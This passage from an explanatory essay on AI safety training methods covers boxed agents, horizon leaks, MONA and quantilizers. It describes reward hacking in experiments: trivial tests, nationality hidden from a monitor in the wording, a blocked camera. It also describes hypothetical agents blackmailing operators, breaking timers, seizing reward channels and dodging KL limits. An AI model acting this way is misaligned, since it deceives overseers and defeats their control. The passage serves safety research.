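Any shortfall between BoMAI's performance and its mentor's eventually shrinks toward zero. BoMAI could also outperform its mentor, whereas an exact imitator can do no better than its demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than its mentor, because it would draw every conclusion that its observations support, which no person does. Given enough data about cancer, for example, it might propose research that the mentor could not have thought of. These gains over the mentor are speculative, and the theorem does not guarantee them.

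The demand on the mentor's time also shrinks. The probability that the agent calls its mentor in a given episode falls toward zero, because the squares of these probabilities add up to a finite number. For example, an agent that called its mentor in episode i with probability 1/i^0.6 would meet this condition, and would call the mentor in about 100 of the first 10,000 episodes and about 630 of the first million.

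The theorem assumes that the agent initially gives some probability, however small, to the true description of the world and of the mentor's behavior. To guarantee this, BoMAI has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds and simulate them all, so nobody could run it. Cohen and colleagues hope that developers will one day add the room and the short horizon to practical agents, though the proofs would not automatically carry over.

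### Teaching the agent that the outside is irrelevant

The room makes schemes involving the outside world useless to the agent, but the agent still has to learn this. As with the box and the camera, reward is ambiguous. It could be the number that the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. An agent that believed it was the number in memory might trick the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that changed the stored rewards of the finished episode.

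Cohen and colleagues address this problem by penalizing memory use. Before it sees any evidence, the agent gives each model of the world a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of memory cells the model uses during an episode. At β = 0.5, a model that needs twenty more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. A model must keep track of the outside world during the episode to predict that the agent's present actions will change its present reward through their effects outside the room. A model that tracks only the room during the episode can leave calculations about the outside world until afterward, when memory use isn't penalized.

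According to the safety theorem, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually settles permanently on models in which outside events caused by its current actions cannot affect its current reward. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model without this property needs more memory than the true model. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks and found that successful agents used larger networks in larger environments. This finding falls far short of establishing the assumption, and they suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it.

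A harsher penalty (a smaller β) probably makes learning less efficient. The true model also needs memory, so the penalty lowers its starting weight, and the proven upper limit on calls to the mentor rises as that weight falls. The agent may need far fewer calls than this limit allows, so the size of the efficiency loss is unknown.

The weakest part of the result is that it holds only eventually, so an agent could do damage before it settles on a safe model. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would not, because it would learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knew enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. This is reasonable for an agent that starts with no knowledge. A language model, however, learns about computers, operators and the outside world from text before its first episode, so the order would be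 reversed.

### What the operator has to understand

In the interview, Cohen says that a boxed agent can be useful only through what the person inside the box understands. The agent can design a bridge or recommend a treatment, but it cannot supervise the construction site or adjust the dose overnight.

The operator's judgment also limits the quality of the advice. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, and they will be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. For example, an engineer in the room can check the calculations for a bridge but can't wait fifty years to see whether it stands before entering the reward. For tasks that a program can check, such as writing a mathematical proof, an automatic grader can replace the operator's judgment and largely remove this limit.

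Cohen and colleagues think developers can fix deception of the operator by trial and error, since the agent has no reason to cause a disaster outside the room. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, a team that now understands the problem better can go in to judge the next one. In the following episode, the team can ask for the best argument that the new proposal will fail, which further improves their judgment.

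They worry more about blackmail. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They reply that the agent could carry out a threat only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing. This works if the operator recognizes the threat and stays calm. It would be less reassuring if the agent had already persuaded the operator to do something harmful whose effects the operator did not understand.

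### How a short horizon can leak

An agent may be able to escape a time limit by tampering with whatever enforces it. Cohen gives the example of an agent that maximizes reward until a timer reports that its hour is up. If the agent can break the clock so that the signal never arrives, it has more time to collect reward. The safety of the limit then depends on how long it takes to break the clock, which may be much less than the time it takes to seize power. An agent with 500 steps left would gain by spending 499 of them breaking the clock if that gave it unlimited steps afterwards. Cohen thinks people might still be fairly comfortable that an agent could not manage this in an hour or so, but he considers it an important concern when choosing a horizon.

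A discount rate inside the training algorithm doesn't depend on a clock that could be broken, but it can fail in a less obvious way. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested agents on a game in which each one plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, so, like building the tool, it gives up some reward now for more later. The researchers set γ = 0, which makes only the immediate reward count, so the agents should always defect. With a simple RL algorithm, they nearly always did.

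Adding population-based training changed the result. This method trains many agents side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though γ was still 0 for every agent. An agent that cooperated a moment ago has a higher reward now, so the selection step tends to copy cooperators. More frequent replacement strengthened the effect.

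Even without selection between agents, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed in three of five runs with γ = 0, and those agents cooperated 80–90% of the time. An agent usually repeats its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when the reward was 0, and mostly defected just after defecting, when the reward was −0.5. Its estimates therefore did not reliably reflect that defecting earns more immediate reward whatever the previous move was.

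Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that learns to predict which articles people will click. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the simulated readers' interests faster and further. The designers wanted the service to improve its predictions only by understanding its readers, but it could also do so by making them more predictable.

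One method moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent receives the benefit of its investments. In the game, this reduced cooperation to near the level of simple RL, though it still reached 20% in some small populations. The method did not work well in the news simulation.

These agents were tiny, and the policies in the population experiment had a single adjustable number. The experiments show that setting γ = 0 does not guarantee a myopic agent, but they provide little evidence about whether a leak of this kind could produce one that plans a takeover. Ordinary business practice could cause a similar leak. Suppose a company trains a sales agent on the outcome of each conversation, but each year keeps whichever of ten versions brought in the most revenue. It is then selecting for results over a year. This selection is a much weaker pressure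 than millions of training updates, so the effect may be small. To avoid it, the company would have to ignore long-term results when choosing a version, even though they are what it most wants to improve.

### Many short services for one long project

Many short-horizon systems might together finish a long project that none of them would undertake alone. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that advanced AI could consist of services that each perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service, for example, turns one text into another, and then its task is done. It may need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but influencing next year's events would not help it with the task. Developing a better translator can also be a bounded task.

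Drexler points out that human organizations already divide the work on larger projects. Medical research, for example, includes developing techniques, running experiments, modeling cells, comparing proposals and allocating money. A separate AI service could do each of these tasks, while people oversee the experiments and the clinical use, as the law generally requires. In the earlier example, one service could build the tool and get its reward when the tool passed a test, and another could then use it. Neither service would need a horizon of 500 steps, but whoever decides that the tool is worth building would.

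Drexler would leave strategic decisions to people. He accepts that AI systems will take over tactical choices where speed is critical, as in missile defense or financial trading. But he argues that strategy allows time for thought, and that a system that can make excellent decisions can equally well suggest excellent options, from which a person in a hurry could pick one. He therefore sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic control to machines, and expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority.

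In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that this division would hold. Something has to combine the services for each new task, and he thinks a system that did this well would need a broad understanding of the world and probably episodes of unlimited length to carry out and monitor complex plans. He guesses that Drexler would build the coordinator out of bounded services too. In that case, they disagree about how well such a coordinator would perform compared with a single agent trained on the whole job.

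Ngo gives reasons to expect a substantial loss of capability. Many tasks do not divide cleanly into parts. While writing his essay, he had to keep revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he does not see how separate services for understanding and writing could have shared that impression. Drexler's approach also requires each service to have a known purpose, whereas machine learning has often done better when the system works out its own internal divisions. And if many services need the same abilities, building one system that has them all may be more efficient.

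Human coordination also takes a lot of labor. If a thousand services each finish a task every hour, and a person needs one minute to choose each service's next task, the project needs about seventeen people doing nothing else. Drexler's argument that strategy can wait is convincing for a government's nuclear policy, which people revise over years, but less so for a software project in which the next step depends on a test that finished a moment ago. People could decide less often by giving each service longer tasks, but that would lengthen the horizons that the design was supposed to keep short.

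Ngo expects companies to remove the people for this reason. A chief executive who cannot improve on an AI system's advice, or on how another system carries it out, only causes delay, and the company may end up with a single system told to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. If developers trained such a coordinator on the project's final results, it would have an incentive to seize control of its reward even if the services beneath it all remained myopic, and it could use all of those services.

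## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A myopic agent won't spend time building a useful tool unless someone who looks further ahead rewards it for doing so. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The method trains an agent to maximize only the reward for its current step, and an overseer adds to that reward an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a group or another AI model.

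Where ordinary RL trains the agent to maximize the expected discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, MONA trains it to choose the action with the highest immediate reward plus approval,

r₁ + A₁,

where A₁ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

Suppose again that a step of honest work earns 0.8 and a step of building the tool earns nothing at first. If the overseer understands why the tool is useful and gives building it an approval of 0.9, while ordinary work gets none, the agent builds it. A step toward seizing the reward channel also earns nothing at first, and the overseer has no reason to approve of it. If the seizure would take as long as the tool, a short horizon alone can't discourage it without also discouraging the tool. Adding approval makes this possible even if the overseer doesn't recognize the seizure, as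 long as the steps toward it look less useful than the alternatives.

### Reward hacking in one step or several

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behavior that the designers would reject if they understood it. Tampering with the reward channel is one form. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user who is rating its answer. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two actions that work only together, such as covering a camera and then doing something the camera would have caught.

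MONA addresses only multi-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues consider harder to detect than single-step reward hacking. There are far more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations no human has seen before.

The MONA paper's main theorem is about which variables an agent has an incentive to control, meaning those it could control directly to score higher. When choosing an action, an ordinary RL agent has an incentive to control every state of the world and every reward from then until the task ends. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state that its action immediately affects, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The incentive exists if arrows lead from the agent's action, through the variable, to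 something that training maximizes. In ordinary RL, they lead through every later state to a later reward. Under MONA, later rewards don't count toward the present action, so no such path goes beyond the current step.

A MONA agent is still rewarded for approval, so it gains by making an action look better than it is. Developers could ask it to explain each action, which would help the overseer judge the action but also give the agent more opportunity to mislead.

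The theorem is about what training rewards, and a trained network may not behave accordingly. Some of Krueger and colleagues' agents cooperated for the sake of later reward even though γ was 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might develop its own goals and pursue a hack that training never encouraged. They also acknowledge that the first step of a hack might happen to look good to the overseer.

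### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL on three tasks designed to make multi-step hacking possible. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, but ordinary RL also credited early actions with later rewards.

In the first task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to solve short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which a second copy of the model graded for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first copy then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing those tests, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because without this instruction it was too good at such problems for training to improve it.

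After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent was cheating. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Ordinary RL earned the higher observed reward, but MONA did better on good tests that neither agent had seen. The paper plots these scores but doesn't give exact figures. Both agents tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced them.

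It is less obvious why the MONA agent avoided trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the paper's co-authors, about this on the podcast AXRP. Lindner thinks the main reason is probably that the grading model scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considers this realistic, because a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd. The team did not try a grader that scored only correctness. MONA removed the reward for making the tests easy, but the incentive to write good tests apparently came from the overseer's preference for them.

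The second task was to accept or reject invented loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. The model first summarized an application, and a monitor penalized any hint of nationality in the summary. The model then decided from the summary alone, earning 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer (accept the Welsh, reject the English), while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore earn an average of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

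MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary RL scored higher, which was possible only by using the applicant's nationality. The monitor detected almost nothing in either case. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary RL agent's reward fell sharply and MONA's did not change. The ordinary RL agent had hidden the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $355 more than she spent as having very low debt relative to her income, but warned that the margin was extremely thin for an otherwise identical English applicant.

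The monitor may not have caused this concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before the experiment.

In the third task, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid was supposed to push just one of two boxes into a hole. It earned an observed reward of 1 for each box, but a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. The agent could cheat by using one box to block the camera's view, then getting both boxes into the hole. The true reward, which was hidden from the agent, was 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. Apart from a small penalty for each step, cheating earned an observed reward of 2 and a true reward of 0, while honest play earned 1 on both measures.

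*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports outcome frequencies from data that DeepMind released. Agents trained with ordinary RL cheated in 91.5% of games and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA never cheated and did what the designers wanted in 99.9%. Ignoring the time penalty, these rates imply an average observed reward of 1.9 and an average true reward of 0.08 for ordinary RL, while both averages are 1.0 for MONA. MONA also eliminated cheating in an agent that already cheated when training began, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

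### When the overseer is wrong

In the grid experiment, the overseer's approval came from a program that already knew the best way to push one box into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to this approval. An agent that looked only one step ahead then did the right thing less consistently, and needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with large errors, there was still a horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it cheated less than with very unreliable approval.

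The researchers could pick a good horizon because they knew what cheating looked like and could count how often it happened. The agent could safely look further ahead in a version where blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one. A developer who doesn't know which hacks are possible has to make a low guess at how many steps they take.

Approval can also fail when it is based on an action's actual outcome. In the loan task, the researchers tried replacing the grader's opinion of a summary with its outcome. A fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The agent no longer benefited from its own later choices, but it still learned to describe English applicants in gloomier terms. This led the fixed copy to reject them, so nationality again affected the decisions.

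Approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action, because an overseer who waits for the result passes later reward back to the earlier step, which MONA is supposed to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to form the approval estimate, roughly from safest to least safe.

| What the overseer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Rejects plans that the overseer could not carry out |
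| Judges how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Rejects plans whose benefits the overseer cannot see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes | The forecaster may foresee a high reward and not mention that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
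| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Much the same incentives as ordinary RL |
| Lets the agent finish in reality | Ordinary RL |

They used the second method in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases.

Filan doubts that what an overseer imagines will happen is always a safe substitute for what actually happens. He cites an argument by Richard Ngo in which an AI system writes a book and the overseer, after reading the first paragraph, correctly predicts that it will sell. The overseer approves without realizing that the book will sell because it is skillful propaganda. The danger arises when an overseer can predict success, and so has a reason to approve, but cannot predict how it will come about, which would be a reason to refuse.

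Lindner replies that such cases are possible but unlikely when a person thinks a plan through, because people who can't imagine the bad method usually can't foresee its success either. He accepts that a prediction market might fail in this way. His reply is convincing for a plan that the overseer follows step by step, but less so when the agent proposes to delegate. Filan's example is an agent that sets up a company or a program to pursue some target. The overseer can reasonably expect the target to be met without knowing how, as managers routinely do when they approve contracts. The overseer could refuse all such plans, but that would rule out a lot of ordinary business.

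### Moves that nobody would approve

In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but later recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn such a move, because a human overseer would not have seen its value in advance. They expect MONA to earn less observed reward than ordinary RL, almost by definition.

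MONA can still provably do better than imitation. If approval equals the reward an expert could expect to collect by taking over after the action, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation. For example, a Go player might win 55% of games after her usual move and 60% after another move that she tends to overlook. An imitator plays her usual move, but a MONA agent plays the better one. A third move might win 90% of games when a brilliant player follows it up, but only 40% when she does. The agent never learns that move, because its approval depends on how well she would follow it up. If the approval came from a perfect player, the agent would play perfectly too.

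This guarantee requires the expert's true chances of winning, which an overseer can only estimate. Having the expert play on and counting the wins would measure them, but that is the fourth method in the table, and a similar method led to hacking again in the loan task. The safer forms of approval therefore don't guarantee that the agent will beat the expert.

The loss may be smaller than the Go example suggests. Filan, who follows computer Go, points out that Lee Sedol thought hard about the move rather than dismissing it, and that commentators quickly began to see its merits. People can understand some of the surprising openings that Go programs have discovered by looking about ten moves ahead, in a game of about 200. Filan suggests training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner likes the idea and expects such training could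 reach a clearly superhuman level, because people can recognize better moves than they can come up with. He often recognizes that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he would not have thought of it. But he doesn't claim that MONA would match ordinary RL where the reward is well specified.

Go is also an unusually unfavorable case for MONA. Winning is what the designers want, so ordinary RL has no flawed reward to exploit, and any limit on the agent can only make it play worse. In the programming task the reward was flawed, and the MONA agent wrote better programs despite earning a lower observed reward. How much useful capability MONA loses therefore depends on how well the developer can measure success. The three experiments were all designed to invite reward hacking, so they cannot show how much MONA would lose on a task with a reliable score.

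### The price of an opinion at every step

Ordinary RL can use one grade at the end of a task, but MONA needs a judgment of each step. If a task has 100 steps and a person takes two minutes to judge each one, judging 10,000 attempts takes over 33,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work. If the same person can grade a finished result in ten minutes, grading 10,000 of them takes less than one year. Lindner says approval is expensive to produce and probably costs more than MONA saves in computation. But in some experiments he saw signs that MONA learned from less data, because an agent that has learned good first steps starts its later exploration from better positions.

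Developers can lose less capability by using longer steps. Lindner suggests letting an agent work for an hour and judging whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result. But MONA offers no protection within a step, so he would choose the longest step in which the agent could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm. Farquhar and colleagues add that the overseer must be able to evaluate the whole step accurately. They warn that a safe step for strongly superhuman agents might have to be very short, and nobody knows how short.

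A model could give most of the approval judgments, as in the first two experiments. Heath tested a simple version of this in the grid world. He trained two small classifiers, one to predict good behavior and one to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. His best agent never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of games. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's experiment, and most of his results come from a single run. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. His result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe or how much it reduces performance, since a longer run might have produced either competence or cheating.

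Ordinary chatbots would lose almost no additional capability under MONA. Developers typically train them on people's ratings of single responses, without rewarding a response for what happens later in the conversation, and Lindner describes this as a kind of MONA. The loss arises when developers train agents to carry out long tasks, where they would otherwise reward early actions for the final result.

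### Advice to wait

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still notice reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm, so MONA was not worth the possible loss of performance. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, and presented MONA as a method to study before much more capable systems need it.

They made an exception for cases where a developer cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and does not trust the monitor to catch them all. Suppose an agent trained to make money on a computer starts emailing ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If the developers use ordinary RL to penalize the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves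 the resistant bacteria alive. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward unless the overseer thinks it helps with the task.

The advice depends on how often developers catch the hacks. GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about a secret test suite, which looks like a multi-step hack and suggests that the problem has become more pressing since early 2025. But METR detected it, so it does not show that monitoring has stopped working.

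There is much less evidence about how MONA performs on long, realistic tasks. The two language-model experiments had only two steps each. In a third experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary RL to teach them to collude and MONA not to. Under both methods the agents learned to bid honestly up to their limits, so the comparison was inconclusive. Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that the team had started with more complex tasks, but that the agents of the time explored too poorly for any RL method to train them well. He thought this would be much easier by then, and recommended testing how close MONA can come to the best possible agent on a task where developers really want one.

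## Quantilizers and training tied to a base policy

MONA requires an overseer to evaluate every step. A developer can avoid this by letting an agent search for high reward while limiting how far it departs from a base policy, a familiar pattern of behavior that the agent has usually learned by imitation. Hardly anyone seizes control of the process that sets their pay, so an agent that stays close enough to human behavior should hardly ever seize control of its reward.

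Jessica Taylor formalized this idea as the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. A quantilizer ranks the actions the base policy might take by expected score. It then picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction q, keeping the base policy's relative probabilities. At q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%. At q = 1, it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches 0, its behavior approaches always taking the highest-scoring action the base policy might take.

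MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI system asked to cure cancer. The system could lower cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose this plan, however well it scores, because people would almost never propose it. For the same reason, it is unlikely to hand the job to a second AI system that maximizes the score without restraint.

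### The limit on harm

Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under the base policy. The quantilizer never takes any other action, so it multiplies these probabilities by 1/q to make them add up to 1. An action that straddles the cutoff gets a smaller share. For every action, therefore,

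Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative and which the developer may know nothing about. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. If the base policy causes a disaster in one task in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a disaster in at most one task in ten million. The design's main attraction is that the developer doesn't have to list the harmful actions.

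Taylor also proved that no other design gets more reward under the same limit. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the argument. An agent that makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does could exceed the limit, because all the harm might lie in that action. Among agents that stay within the limit, the quantilizer has the highest expected reward. An agent that picks the action with the best combined score for reward and resemblance to what people do has no such protection. *When to use quantilization* points out that such an agent tends to settle on one action, which might be the harmful one.

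A quantilizer can make harm up to 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy. The increase is usually smaller, because many harmful actions score badly and the quantilizer discards them. Tampering with reward becomes the full 1/q times as likely, because it earns the highest possible score and so always falls in the top fraction.

### The price of a higher score

How much performance a developer gives up depends on how the base policy's scores are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the average score in the top fraction q is φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean, where z is the cutoff for that fraction and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z.

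| Fraction q | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Harm, as a multiple of the base policy's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.8 | up to 10 |
| 1% | 2.7 | up to 100 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | up to 1,000 |
| One in a million | 4.9 | up to 1,000,000 |

Moving from the top 1% of actions to the top millionth raises the average from 2.7 to 4.9 standard deviations above the mean and multiplies the permitted harm by 10,000. On a test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the score would rise from 140 to 174. Most of the benefit is already available at 1%, so a developer who stops there gives up comparatively little. But if a few very rare actions are far better than all the others, as a cure for a disease would be, a developer would need a tiny q to find them.

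A developer can get a similar guarantee by running an imitator a hundred times and keeping the attempt that scores best. The chance that a given action is among the hundred attempts is at most 100 × D(a), so no action becomes more than a hundred times as likely. Reaching the top millionth would take about a million attempts.

### Many steps

The guarantee becomes useless if the agent quantilizes separately at every step. With q = 0.1, each step can make an action ten times as likely, so a sequence of 20 actions can become 10²⁰ times as likely. A sequence that the base policy would produce once in 10²⁰ tasks could become routine. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

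The obvious correction is to rank complete courses of action and pick from the top 10%, which permits at most ten times the base policy's harm over the whole task. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for a version of this, in problems with a finite number of possible situations. But the correction greatly reduces capability. The imitator in the earlier fifty-step example finishes about one attempt in 70,000, so a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of its attempts finishes about one in 7,000. To finish every time, the quantilizer needs a q of 1 in 70,000, which permits 70,000 times the base policy's harm. For a task with a hundred such steps, that limit rises to about five billion times.

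So a quantilizer can greatly improve single decisions at modest risk, but on long tasks that the imitator usually fails, it will usually fail too unless its designers give up most of its guarantee.

### Good deeds that nobody measures

The derivation assumes that unmeasured effects are never good. Suppose a hospital scores nurses only by how many patients they see, but many nurses also catch wrong prescriptions. The nurses in the top 10% may be those who never stop to check. A quantilizer that imitates them loses that benefit, and its net harm can be far more than ten times the average nurse's, because the average nurse's net harm may be zero.

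Carey proves that a weaker guarantee holds if unmeasured benefits have a known maximum. If unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* treats unbounded effects as the right assumption for a fully general autonomous agent, because its actions can have effects far into the future. The guarantee is therefore most useful for limited tasks, where doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

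Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated games with deliberately flawed rewards. A car was supposed to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. A one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward. A pinball player earned the ordinary game score, which it could raise in a way the designer didn't want, by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the best-scoring human games.

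Ordinary RL agents exploited the flaw in all three games and did badly by the true measure, and the quantilizers beat them each time. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and at pinball, even though pinball was the only game in which the guarantee applied. A shortage of examples may partly explain this, since the top 1% of Carey's human games was 38 of 3,835 for the robot, nine of 901 for the car and about four of 380 for pinball. If so, part of the lost capability comes from using data inefficiently, because selecting only the best demonstrations discards most of them.

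### A penalty for drifting away

Developers of language models have used a softer limit, KL regularization. They subtract from the reward a penalty equal to β, a number that sets its strength, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the base policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)].

Here π(y) is the probability of response y. The divergence is the average evidence a response gives that it came from the trained policy rather than the base policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

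The policy that maximizes reward minus penalty has an exact formula, which Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, describe as well known:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where R(y) is the reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a base policy gives an honest answer 99.9% of the time, for a reward of 0.5, and a deceptive answer 0.1% of the time, for a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the best policy deceives 13% of the time. At β = 0.05, it deceives 96% of the time. The result is very sensitive to a setting that developers choose by trial and error.

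A limit on KL divergence is also looser than a quantilizer's limit. A quantilizer with q = 1/22,000 diverges from its base policy by about 10 nats, and it can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million action to at most 2.2%. An agent limited only to the same 10 nats of divergence can raise that chance to about 76%, because the divergence is an average over actions and nearly all of it can come from one action. Under both limits, an action that is impossible under the base policy stays impossible.

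### What an imitator cannot rule out

In practice, the base policy is a model's imperfect prediction of what people would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that the errors in this prediction would let a sufficiently capable agent escape the limit.

An imitator is trained with the loss −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to what the person did. The loss grows without bound as p approaches 0, so training severely penalizes the imitator for ruling out an action that a person then takes. Assigning a 0.1% probability to an action that people never take adds only about 0.001 to the loss. A good predictor therefore assigns some probability to actions that no person would take, especially in situations it has never seen.

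An agent can be close to a good imitator of people without being close to the people themselves. Suppose people never do X and the imitator gives X a probability of 1%. The imitator is still an excellent model of people, because their divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. An agent that does X exactly 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator, but its divergence from people is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do.

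The main theorem shows how much an agent could gain from this. It is about an ideal imitator that predicts by Solomonoff induction, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data. A program n bits long starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses count for more, and programs that predict badly lose weight as data arrive.

Any program that predicts people well can be amended with an instruction to pursue nearly the maximum reward once some event E has happened. As long as E has never happened, the original and amended programs have made identical predictions, so no amount of data can favor one over the other. The ideal imitator therefore gives the amended program at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, where Δ is the length of the added instruction in bits. Since every program has such an amended version, the imitator must give the reward-maximizing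 policy a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) when E first happens, however decent its demonstrators were.

An RL agent can adopt that policy at a total cost of at most Δ bits of divergence. Cohen and colleagues show that

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d,

where K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something. U is the goal, and "add up the rewards" is a very short program. E is the event. The third term describes a single number, the reward v that the agent aims for multiplied by the probability ξ that the imitator gave to everything so far. The agent can adjust its aim slightly to make this number simple. The constant d covers the few lines of code that search for a good policy.

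No term in the formula grows with how long the agent maximizes reward. If Δ were 100 bits, or 69 nats, an agent allowed an average of 0.01 nats per token could accumulate enough unused allowance in about 7,000 tokens by imitating people perfectly until E happened. It could then maximize reward indefinitely, and the KL limit would not stop it from taking control of the reward process if that were the surest way to maximize reward.

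More training data barely helps. Data can rule out an amended program only if E occurs in the data, and there are always simple events that have not yet occurred, such as the trillionth step of an agent's life. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the amount of data. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

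The theorem is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are probably safe. An imitator acting on its own would adopt the reward-maximizing policy with a probability of about 2^(−Δ), which is negligible when Δ is 100 bits. RL is dangerous because it searches for such improbable policies and makes them likely. A quantilizer with an imitator as its base policy has a weaker form of the same problem, since its guarantee only limits harm to a multiple of what the imitator might do, including through actions that people would never take.

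Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and a trained network may assign a much lower probability to "behave like a person until E, then maximize reward" than an ideal predictor would. The theorem also only shows that a suitable policy exists within the limit, and training might not find it. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is very careful, open-minded reasoning, so developers should worry if better prediction brings networks closer to it.

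### The silent teacher

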